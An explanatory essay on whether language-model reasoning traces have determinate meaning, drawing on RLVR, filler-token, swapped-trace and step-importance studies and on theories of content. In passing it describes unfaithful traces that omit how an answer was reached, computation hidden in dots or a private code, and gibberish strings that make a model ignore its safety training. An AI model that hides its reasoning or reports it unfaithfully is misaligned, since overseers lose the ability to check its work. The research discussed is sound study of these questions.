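# Whether the reasoning traces of language models have determinate content across steps

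## What is a reasoning trace, and what would it mean for its content to be determinate?

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates between a question and its final answer. It usually looks like written working, with short sentences, sums, and connectives such as "so" and "therefore". People tend to read it like a pupil's working in an exam, as a series of claims about the things in the question, each leading to the next. This reading assumes that the words in the trace stand for something definite, and that a repeated word keeps standing for the same thing, at least where the argument needs it to. Whether models' traces meet these conditions depends partly on how the models work and partly on how any string of symbols comes to be about something, which philosophers of language and mind have long debated.

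Suppose a model is told that Mia pays 30 dollars for her dog's grooming and 12 dollars for its food, and is asked how much she pays in total. It generates the trace "The dog costs 30. The food costs 12. So the dog costs 42." and then correctly answers 42. But "the dog costs" seems to refer to the grooming in the first sentence and to everything Mia pays for in the last, and in neither does it have its ordinary meaning, the price of the dog. Most readers make sense of the trace without noticing this. It is much less clear whether they have worked out what the words meant or supplied a meaning of their own.

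In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained a small Llama model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and rewarded it only for right answers. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30 percent discount. The problem gives no price for the dog, but the model's trace put "the cost of the dog" at $100, subtracted the discount to get $70 for the dog, and then correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. Sullivan and Koller think the model conflates the two costs, and they count this as a change in what the terms refer to, not only in style.

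### Tokens and the generation loop

Language models work on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary: whole words, or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, training by next-token prediction gives the model a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. To produce text, the system picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

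S(k+1) = S(k) + M(S(k))

Here S(0) is the user's input, S(k) is the sequence after the model has added k tokens, M is the model, and the plus sign means "append", not addition. (Picking a token involves chance, so strictly M is not a function of the text alone. Levy and colleagues get round this by treating the random seed as part of the input.)

In Mia's case, S(0) is the question. Suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. The first pass produces "The". The second pass runs on the question plus "The" and produces "dog". The pass that produces "42" runs on the question and every word of the trace before it. The same loop then produces the final answer, and nothing in the mechanism marks where the trace stops and the answer starts. The two differ in how they are handled during training and in what people use them for.

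Within a single pass, the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector over many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model link "it" to "class". The numbers computed inside the model are its activations, and software normally stores some of them in a key-value cache so that the next pass doesn't have to recompute them.

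As Levy and colleagues point out, a fresh pass over the same tokens would exactly reproduce everything in the cache. So the cache isn't a private memory separate from the text, at least in the sense that matters here, and the model carries information from one pass to the next only in the tokens. It doesn't follow that a person reading the tokens can see everything the model gets out of them. The vectors the model computes at "dog" may hold much that the word would never convey to an English speaker, and later passes can draw on all of it.

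### What could have the content

Content is what an expression or internal state stands for or means, as opposed to its form. Reference is the part of content that links a word to the thing it is about. Before asking whether a trace's content is determinate, we have to settle what is supposed to have that content, and there are at least three candidates.

One is the word type, "dog" as an entry in the dictionary or in the model's vocabulary. In English, it has the same meaning in every trace. The type does not change between Mia's first sentence and her last, so the puzzle cannot come up at this level.

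The second candidate is the occurrence, which is a particular "dog" in the trace, following a particular question and earlier words (its prefix). The "dog" in the first sentence and the "dog" in the third are two occurrences with different prefixes, so they can differ in what they contribute. The apparent shift from grooming to total would be a difference between occurrences.

The content might instead belong to the activations at that position. Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two conditions for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must reliably carry information about the feature, and the system must use that information in its later processing. In Mia's example, we would ask whether the activations at the first "dog" carry information about the grooming bill, and whether the model uses that information later. A phrase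 such as "the dog costs" covers several tokens, so we would also have to decide which positions to examine.

For a given model, the occurrence and its activations come as a pair. The same prefix yields the same activations, and nothing that the model generates later can alter the ones at an earlier word. The pairing breaks as soon as a different model processes the same text, because its activations will differ while the English stays as it was. So the two could disagree about content. The first "dog" in the trace might refer to Mia's dog, as a word of English, while the activations at that position track her grooming bill. Levy and colleagues guard against confusing the two with a pair of terms: "reasoning tokens" for the sequence that the model processes, and "reasoning text" for the same sequence as a reader takes it in English. (Their own proposal is to treat the tokens as the stored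 state of a computation.)

### From prompting to reward

Reasoning traces began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a question, each with steps written by a person, and found that large models would then write out steps too. This more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K. They used "chain of thought" to mean any series of intermediate steps in natural language that leads to the output. They wrote that such a chain suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but that how to fully describe the computation behind the answer was an open question.

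They also checked some of the chains by hand. Of 50 that ended in a right answer, 48 were sound and two had got there by coincidence. This good result is unsurprising, because the models had learned from human text and were imitating human working included in their prompts. The obvious way to interpret the chains was therefore to read them as ordinary English.

The next generation of models learned to produce traces without being shown examples each time. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates this from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Much of the training used what *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of openly released models, named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model generates a response, and a program checks the answer. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, 10 points in *Tulu 3*, and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the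 rewarded kind of response more likely. For the GSM8K problems, the program extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer. On the problem about Mia, the model would receive 10 points whether the trace ended with "So the dog costs 42", "So Mia pays 42" or something unintelligible, provided that 42 was the last number.

Sullivan and Koller state the point mathematically. What RLVR maximises is the probability of the right answer given the question, and that probability is a sum over all possible traces:

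P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

This sum has no separate term for the wording of the trace, so traces that tend to lead to the right answer raise the total however they are worded. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce traces from a fixed set of examples and is penalized for departing from their wording.

RLVR, then, puts no direct pressure on the trace, but training can still constrain it in other ways. In *Tulu 3*, training also subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. The penalty applies to the whole response, including the trace, so it keeps the wording close to what it was. Rewarding right answers also puts indirect pressure on the steps, because sound steps presumably lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. *Reinforcement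 Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026) defends the view in its title with a measure that assesses the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Even if that view is right about steps in general, this pressure would do little to correct a phrase like "the dog costs", which was odd but did not make the answer wrong.

Training can constrain the wording of a trace only loosely, as DeepSeek's models show. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the Chinese company trained its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct answers, rather than by teaching it to follow reasoning examples that people had selected. An earlier version, R1-Zero, skipped the stage of imitating written solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its only rewards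 were for accuracy and for keeping to a set format. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes R1-Zero's output as hard to read and prone to mixing languages, chiefly English and Chinese. For R1, the developers added several thousand examples of conversational, human-like thinking and a reward for language consistency. Both measures act on the trace directly, but neither checks what its words refer to. "So the dog costs 42" would count as consistent English whatever "the dog" referred to.

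Outsiders often never see the trace. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, and that OpenAI released a rewritten summary for a celebrated mathematical proof in 2026. A competent summary of Mia's trace would almost certainly read "the total is 42", which would leave out the evidence of a shift.

### Determinate, stable, faithful

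Let I(e,k) be the interpretation of an expression e at step k, where a step is a sentence or line that a reader would count as one move. This means k now counts sentences rather than tokens. In Mia's trace, e is "the dog costs", which occurs at steps 1 and 3. Its possible referents include the price of the animal, the grooming bill, and the total Mia pays.

The content of e at step k is determinate if the facts single out one value for I(e,k). Which facts count depends on the theory of content, so an expression can be determinate on one theory and indeterminate on another. A standard example, which Millière and Buckner repeat, is a state in a frog's nervous system that flies, and occasionally bees, set off. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is FLY-OR-BEE, and the frog is never mistaken when it snaps at a bee. Theories that appeal to function are meant to allow for error.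 On these theories, the content depends on what the state was selected for, so it is FLY, and the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a bee. Mia's first sentence has the same problem. At step 1 the grooming bill and the running total are both 30, so the number doesn't determine which of them "the dog costs" stands for.

An expression is stable if I(e,k) is the same at every step where it occurs. An expression can be determinate at each step and still be unstable. For example, "the dog costs" might definitely refer to the grooming bill at step 1 and to the whole payment at step 3. Its reference could also be indeterminate without changing, if the same candidates remain open at both steps. Instability is often harmless, since words like "it" and "the rest" change their reference from sentence to sentence in any well-written proof. It causes problems when a later step relies on an earlier one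 being about the same thing and it wasn't.

A correct answer doesn't determine what the words in a trace stood for. Sullivan and Koller print a trace from a small Gemma model on a problem in which Lily made 50 friends, Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the model must find how many they made together. The trace correctly gives Amy 70. It then computes Lily's total as 50 + 50 = 100 and adds 20 to get 120, the right answer. Read as English, the line about Lily is false, since she has 50 friends. Yet 50 + 50 + 20 is a valid way to work out the sum. If "Lily's total friends" stood at that point for what the two girls would have without Amy's extra 20, the line is true and the next one follows from it. The answer of 120 is consistent with either a false statement about Lily followed by a lucky recovery or a true statement about something else in misleading words.

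Faithfulness is a different kind of property, which a trace has if it correctly reports the process that produced the answer. Such a trace is about the model, whereas the sentence "The food costs 12" is about dog food. Levy and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A trace is plausible if it convinces human readers and sets out a valid path to the solution, even if the model took a different path.

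### How these properties come apart

Suppose that Mia's model had written "The grooming costs 30. The food costs 12. So Mia pays 42." Every phrase is clear, every sentence is true, and no term changes its reference. Suppose also that the prompt included a note giving 42 as the answer, and that the model copied the answer from it. The trace's content is then determinate and stable, but the trace is unfaithful because it omits the copying.

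Conversely, a trace can be faithful even if a phrase in it is unstable by the standards of English. In the original trace, the model might really have registered the grooming price first, then the food price, and then added the two, using "the dog costs" as a label for whatever amount it had reached. Someone who knew how the label was used could then read the process off the trace correctly. But a trace with no content cannot be faithful, because nothing in it could be correct.

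Researchers can test whether a trace affects the answer by changing the trace. Sullivan and Koller replaced each of their models' traces with traces of similar length that the same model had written for other questions, then measured how probable the original answer was. It became less probable on average in every model, by 0.69 in one of the Llama runs trained with RLVR. This shows that the particular tokens mattered, but not that they mattered because of what they mean in English. A trace for another question supplies the wrong numbers, and would do so even if the model wrote its traces in a private code.

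Elsewhere the effect is weaker. In 2025 work described by Quanta Magazine, Weiyan Shi and her co-authors at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in openly available reasoning models had minimal causal impact on the models' answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Many of those steps may still be meaningful sentences. A step can even be faithful without affecting the answer. If a model has in effect settled on 42 before it writes anything, and then correctly explains how it got there, deleting the whole trace would not change the answer.

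The remaining case is a trace that affects the answer but has no content. Imagine a model that always produces the same string of nonsense syllables before answering questions like Mia's, and that gets them wrong when someone deletes the string. No English speaker could say what the syllables stand for. They may stand for nothing and merely let the model do more computation before it answers. On a theory that ties content to use inside the system, they might still have some content.

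## Can intermediate tokens improve answers without meaning what they say?

Models much like the one with the nonsense syllables exist. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to process a row of dots before answering. On one task, the dots raised their accuracy from near chance to perfect. Other researchers have since trained models on reasoning steps from a different problem, or measured how much each sentence or word affects the answer. These results bear on the tempting argument that written steps must mean what they appear to mean because models answer better when they write them out.

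### Dots in place of steps

The 3SUM task gives the model a list of short strings of digits and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. Long lists are hard because the number of triples grows with the cube of the length, whereas one layer of attention relates tokens only in pairs. On lists of twelve strings, models with dots got 100 percent right. Models that had to answer immediately got 66 percent, which Pfau and colleagues count as nearly random, even though these models had five times as much training.

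The dots give the model extra positions to compute at. In the solution Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot's position holds the sum of one pair of strings, the next layer checks whether a third string completes it, and the answer position looks across all the dots for a match. None of this shows in the text, where every dot is the same.

The models needed special training to achieve this. Half of their training examples contained dots, and the other half had the pair sums written out in a fixed order. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71 percent. Pfau and colleagues also tried training with more human-like written working, in which one result determines what to calculate next. In eight of nine runs, the models learned nothing from this that they could transfer to the dots.

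That failure reflects a limit on what filler can do. A dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so it cannot pass a result on through the text. The model can compute at all the dots in parallel, but no chain of dependent calculations can be deeper than its stack of layers. A transformer with filler therefore stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while a long enough written chain can take it beyond that class. For a long serial calculation, the trace has to contain something that varies with the intermediate results, though this could be a private code rather than English.

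Filler tokens can improve the answers of some large models without special training, although in 2024 the effect seemed confined to the laboratory because commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained to use filler. The prompts placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between question and answer, and included five worked examples in the same format. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations and from 54 to 72 percent on questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", but only from 21 to 24 percent on sums of two looked-up facts. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition. Filler also helped when a model wrote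 it itself. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, went from 29 to 39 percent on the equations when it wrote 25 dots.

Brauer and colleagues then examined the activations behind the dots with the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the network into the tokens it would favour if the network stopped there. Suppose the problem is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). In problems of this type, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum (80) in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the total was missing. Replacing the activations at one question's dots with those from another question also pushed the answer towards the other question's answer, so the model was using these activations.

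A dot in such a row has no meaning in English, but the activations at its position carry information about a particular number, and the model uses that information later. These are the two conditions that Millière and Buckner give for an internal state to represent something, so the trace may have content in its activations even though its text has none.

### Search traces for the wrong maze

Unlike a row of dots, every line of the traces in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) is a statement that can be checked. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a trace of a search through it, and a correct path. The searches used A\*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest total of steps so far plus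 estimated steps remaining. Each line of the trace records a cell joining the list ("create") or leaving it ("close"). For example, with a start at (1,3) and a goal at (2,5), the line "create 1 4 c1 c2" means that cell (1,4) has joined the list, one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal.

Because this notation has an exact meaning, Valmeekam and colleagues could write a program that checks the models' traces by replaying the search line by line. The program rejects a trace if it even once enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the list, or if it never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

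The first tests used models that had learned from correct traces. A model trained on loop-free mazes solved 79.9 percent of new mazes of that type, and 2.3 percent of its correct paths followed an invalid trace. For a model trained on mazes with randomly scattered walls, that share was 18.9 percent. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, 16.2 percent of the answers were correct, and nearly half of those followed an invalid trace.

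Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if a valid trace reliably predicted a correct path, every correct path would come with one. This is a strict standard, because these traces can run to thousands of tokens. A rate of 97.7 percent is roughly what we would expect from a model that mostly relies on its trace and sometimes recovers from an error. The harder mazes are better evidence for their view, because we can infer very little about the trace from a correct answer there.

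In the more striking experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues kept the mazes and correct paths in the training data but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with an accurate record of the search through a different maze. They compared the resulting models with models trained on correctly matched traces and, for the loop-free mazes, with one trained on paths alone. The table gives the percentage of correct paths. "Corridors" are loop-free mazes with long passages, and "caves" are open layouts generated by a random walk.

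| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Loop-free | Corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Loop-free | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

When a swapped-trace model produced a correct path, the trace before it was never valid. These models had learned to write search records unrelated to the maze they were solving, yet they did about as well as the others or much better. With a smaller training set, accuracy fell when some of the traces were swapped and recovered when nearly all were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

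Further training with rewards for correct paths did not reliably make the traces more valid. It raised the random-walls model's accuracy on random-walls mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. In the loop-free model, that share stayed at about 98 percent.

The shuffled training traces were meaningful records of other mazes, so the experiment doesn't show that the traces were meaningless. When a model writes "create 1 4 c1 c2" and (1,4) is a wall, the line is wrong because it has a meaning in the notation. The swapped-trace models do show that a trace can help without being true of the problem. Shuffling removed every link between trace and maze, so nothing in that training taught the models to put information about the maze into the trace. A swapped trace may therefore help as a row of dots would, by giving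 the model more positions at which to compute.

The results also don't settle whether models trained on correct traces rely on them, because two models can reach similar scores even if one follows the search and the other ignores what the lines mean. To find out, researchers would have to replace the traces of a model trained on correct ones while it runs. Sullivan and Koller tried this kind of replacement with word problems, and the original answers became less likely.

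### Traces as prompts that a model writes for itself

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, build on these findings to argue that users shouldn't treat the text before an answer as a record of thinking or as a reason to trust the answer. In one of their studies, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. They also report that DeepSeek R1's long traces were the best material for training smaller models, although human readers rated them the least interpretable.

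Their explanation of why traces help, which they describe as speculative, is that a trace is an addition to the prompt. Let T be a task and A some extra text. For some choices of A,

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

On this view, training teaches a model to write such an A for each task, and the text need not make sense to people. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to attacks in which a string of gibberish gets a model to ignore its safety training. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the process is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. He thinks the model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval, and that the trace makes it more likely to retrieve a useful string.

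The inequality surely holds for many traces, but it doesn't show whether the model uses their meaning. Suppose someone adds "Remember to include the dog food" to the question about Mia. The model becomes more likely to answer 42, so the sentence counts as a useful addition to the prompt, and the obvious explanation is that the model processed it as a hint about dog food. In another case, gibberish might satisfy the same inequality. To tell these cases apart, we need to know *why* a given A works, which the formula doesn't specify.

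Kambhampati and colleagues claim that intermediate tokens need not have any interpretable meaning, though they allow that some do. They exempt tool calls, such as a request to a search engine, because a system outside the model has to interpret them. Their stronger suggestion is that any meaning a human finds in a trace may be a coincidence, left over from human text in the training data. The maze experiments show that this is possible for ordinary traces but don't establish it. A model that learned to write "Amy has 70" from human examples may also have learned to use the phrase much as people do.

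Their argument is weaker for the "aha" that DeepSeek's developers noticed in R1's traces. They write that a person's "aha" may mark a sudden change of internal state, but that the model has no such state and its next pass differs only in having one more token in its input. They are right about the next pass. But the activations at earlier positions can hold intermediate results, as the dots showed, and these can change from one position to the next. Researchers could test whether "aha" ever coincides with such a change.

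### Do the results carry over to larger models?

A small network trained only on mazes may tell us little about a model trained on a large part of the internet. A word such as "cost" in a reasoning model's trace has a long history of human use, whereas "create" and "close" in the maze models have no history outside the training set. In the swapped set, they also had no connection with the maze being solved. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher interviewed for its article accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not generalize to the newest commercial ones.

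Some evidence comes from models with ordinary language training. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3 8B, an existing language model with 8 billion parameters, and report largely consistent results. Kambhampati and colleagues describe related experiments on question answering, in which Llama and Qwen models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed those trained on correct traces. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers chose the bad traces for them. The filler results come from much larger models with no such training, but they concern dots and counting, not sentences.

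Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results in Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The paper had reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. If he is right, this answers an argument about how well models can reason, but it doesn't affect the maze findings. The swapped-trace models were good at their task, and higher accuracy couldn't show that their traces described the right maze. Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, but outsiders can't check this without the raw traces.

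### Which steps change the answer

Instead of training models on strange traces, researchers can take an ordinary trace and ask which parts of it make a difference. The Northeastern and Berkeley study, in which many steps barely affected the answer, is Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They alter the numbers in a step slightly, stop the trace there, append "The final result is", and see how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to test whether it is sufficient. The score is the average size of the two changes:

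TTS = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has very little effect on the prediction, which for their main counts means a true-thinking score (TTS) of 0.005 or less. Suppose we change "The food costs 12" to "The food costs 13" in Mia's trace. If this lowers the probability of 42 from 0.99 to 0.98 when the first sentence is intact, and has no effect when the first sentence is altered, the score is ½ × (0.01 + 0) = 0.005, and the food sentence counts as decorative. This could easily happen, because the model can get the price of the food from the question.

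On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps of one mid-sized model (Qwen3.6-35B) scored below the threshold, against about 35 percent for the very large Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Low-scoring steps were mixed in with high-scoring ones, and included calculations and apparent checks of earlier work. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on these shortened traces. Its average trace on these problems shrank by one third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the paper reports a 66 percent cut), with no loss of accuracy.

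Stopping the trace early has a drawback, however. Some sentences matter because of what the model writes after them. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model carry on. At each sentence S they generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that started again from just before it. From the second group they used only those in which a sufficiently different sentence, T, took its place. The importance of S is the distance between the two resulting distributions of final answers:

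importance(S) = D( answers after T ‖ answers after S )

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations shifted the answer most when they forced the model to answer early, but when they let it continue and resampled the rest of the trace, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt and turned back. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace begins by reasoning that five digits at four bits each make 20. (The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits.) Suppose the next sentence is "Let me check this by converting to decimal." It contains no result, so it would hardly affect an answer forced at that point. But it could lead to a calculation that exposes the mistake, and resampling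 would then show that the sentence was important.

Their evidence comes mainly from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. It is still a better test of meaning than most such experiments provide, because the replacement sentences had to differ from the originals on an automatic measure of similarity. If replacing a plan with a different one changes the answer, the model is at least sensitive to some difference between them, which could be their meaning or wording that tends to go with it. Replacing the plan with a close paraphrase would help separate the two, since a model that responds to meaning should treat the paraphrase much like the original.

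### Which words change the next word

Deleting a single word from a reasoning trace can change which word the model is most likely to produce next. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted one earlier word at a time from a trace and recomputed the probabilities for the next word. In one trace, the most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4 percent. After they deleted an earlier "and", "complete" fell to 8.5 percent and "significant" became the most likely, at 12.1 percent. When they asked the same model whether deleting "and" would change its output, it answered no.

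Across four models and three benchmarks, the models gave this mistaken "no" for 10.7 to 79.7 percent of the words whose deletion had changed the prediction. Human annotators judged 87 percent of 150 such words from one model superfluous to the reasoning step. Jiang and colleagues describe these words as semantically irrelevant but able to influence the model.

"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the question, not meaningless. "And" has a meaning and also shapes the grammar of what follows, so it is not very surprising that deleting it changes which of two almost equally likely adjectives the model chooses. The models' denials show that they are poor at predicting their own behaviour, but not what the word contributed when it was there.

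Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each word of the question influenced the whole response, with more mixed results. When they blanked out the stored activations of the single most influential word, the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K fell from 72.3 to 44.2 percent, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. When they instead blanked out the most influential word that the model judged irrelevant, accuracy rose to 81.2 percent. The most influential words therefore include both essential quantities and distractions. One weakness of the second test is that its instructions told the model that common function words are almost always filler. But the gap between the two results suggests that the model's judgments of relevance tracked a real difference between the words.

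### From "replaceable" to "without content"

Deletion and replacement tests measure whether a model uses a step, but an unused sentence can still mean something. If a proof states the same total twice, a reader can skip the second statement without loss, but it is still a true statement about the total. Likewise, "The food costs 12" can still state the price even if the model takes the price from the question.

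Zhao and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates high-scoring from low-scoring steps. Adding it to the activations at a step sometimes made the model follow an altered step it had been ignoring, and subtracting it sometimes made the model ignore one it had been following. Neither intervention changed the words of the step. If an ignored sentence had no content, the same English sentence would gain and lose its meaning as the researchers adjusted a vector inside one model. It seems wrong to say this of the sentence, but less obviously wrong to say it of the activations, whose content may well depend on what the model does with them.

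A token's influence on the answer also doesn't show that the token has its ordinary meaning. Dots influence the answer but mean nothing in English. A misplaced word can influence it through grammar, and a swapped search trace can help a model solve a maze that the trace doesn't describe. Evidence for ordinary meaning has to connect what a token would mean to a reader with what the model is doing at that point.

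Brauer and colleagues report evidence of this kind from DeepSeek V3. When the model solved systems of equations with filler dots in place of written steps, the intermediate values were spread across the dots in the order the network's layers normally form them. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations directly before the position where the model wrote it. The written number therefore matched the number the model was working with, at the right place, at least for one model following a fixed format. But numerals are the easy part of a trace. In Sullivan and Koller's grooming problem, the 70 was correct and the difficulty was with the words beside it.

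## What do functional accounts say the tokens mean?

To say what "the cost of the dog" stood for in the grooming problem, we need a view about how symbols get their content. On functional accounts, a state's content depends on what it does in a system, or on what a selection process shaped it to do. So a token can have a definite content that an English reader would get wrong.

### Content from a role in reasoning

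According to conceptual role semantics, a concept has its content because of the part it plays in thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of the concept "vixen". To have it is to be prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen, and that a vixen is a mammal. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, builds a theory of meaning on this idea. Concepts get their content from their role, thoughts get theirs from the concepts in them, and words get their meaning from the thoughts people can use them to express. He can be exact about logical words. If reasoning alone settles the content of such words, a concept C expresses "and" for a thinker when

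P, Q ⇒ C(P,Q)  and  C(P,Q) ⇒ P, Q

where the arrow stands for an implication that is immediate and obvious to that thinker.

Harman assigns roles to concepts rather than whole thoughts, because most thoughts never recur. The belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola, for example, has a clear content but no regular role in anyone's thinking. The sentences of a reasoning trace also lack regular roles, so any content in "So the dog costs 42" comes from the roles of "dog", "costs" and "42" elsewhere.

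Harman also distinguishes using symbols to calculate, as when you add up a column of figures, from using them to communicate, as when you tell someone the total. He takes calculation to be the basic use, the one that fixes content. This view suits reasoning traces because, although they look like explanations addressed to a reader, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards shapes them only as a means to the answer.

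In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the theory to language models. They point out that we can imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, and stamps that exist only online. All of these are connected with paying, letters and delivery. A model that assigns high probability to people putting stamps on letters to have them delivered has acquired part of the concept, even though it has never seen a stamp. A model can learn such connections from text because human concepts produced the text, much as we can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have all of human meaning, and they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

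We could test Mia's trace this way by asking the model further questions after it writes "So the dog costs 42". If it concludes that Mia has 58 dollars left out of 100, but not that someone could buy the dog for 42, then "the dog costs" has roughly the role of "Mia pays". Block (1997) says in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that a symbol's role includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances, so the answers the model would give are part of the phrase's role even if nobody asks the questions.

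It is less clear how this view allows for mistakes. Harman answers this in part by including relations to the world in a concept's role, so someone who applies "green" to a grey fruit in bad light has a false thought. He also treats the inferences that define a concept as tendencies that other factors can override. For example, a person may keep two beliefs she knows to be inconsistent because she can't see which to give up. But thinkers have tendencies to reason badly as well as to reason well, and the view's defenders have to specify which of them define the concept. Harman and other naturalists try to do this in descriptive terms, while normativists such as Robert Brandom appeal to the inferences a thinker *ought* to make.

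Holism is another of the problems that Millière and Buckner list. If a concept's content depends on all its connections, any change in the network may alter the content of every concept in it. By the time Mia's model writes its third sentence, for example, it has added the price of the food, which changes what it would infer from almost anything. On this view, the content of every word would change at every step, even in a perfect proof. To avoid this, the theory needs to identify which inferences matter for a given word, and there is no agreed way to do that.

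Millière and Buckner also note that Block's original version required a role connecting sensory input to behaviour, and that a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. In a trace, the question can partly serve as the input and the final answer as the behaviour.

### Content from selection

Teleosemantics, the other main functional approach, explains meaning through an item's history. Ruth Millikan defines an item's "proper function" by that history, not by its present properties or dispositions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why there are still hearts. A diseased heart has the same function even if it fails to perform it. An item can also have a function that items of its kind rarely perform, as sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs though few ever reach one.

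On functional accounts, what a signal means depends on the system that produces it and the system that responds to it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees, those that hear the eagle call look up, and those that hear the snake call look down. Papineau holds that the response determines the call's content, and that a call is true when the response would help the monkeys survive. If a monkey gives the leopard call when the wind has moved a branch, the call is false because climbing a tree doesn't help the others survive.

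Training can stand in for evolution here. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that a pattern of weights has the function of reducing the model's errors, because that effect is why training kept it. Unlike random mutation, training moves the weights in the direction of fewer errors, but they doubt that this difference matters. They seem right, since the theory requires only that a state's useful effects explain why the state is there.

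A sentence in a trace may be entirely new and so have no history of its own. Millikan deals with such cases through derived functions, which a new item gets from the device that produced it. She adds that when the device works in abnormal conditions, its product may be unable to perform its function. In a reasoning model, the trained network is the device that produces the sentence and also its consumer, because later passes of the network respond to the output of earlier ones.

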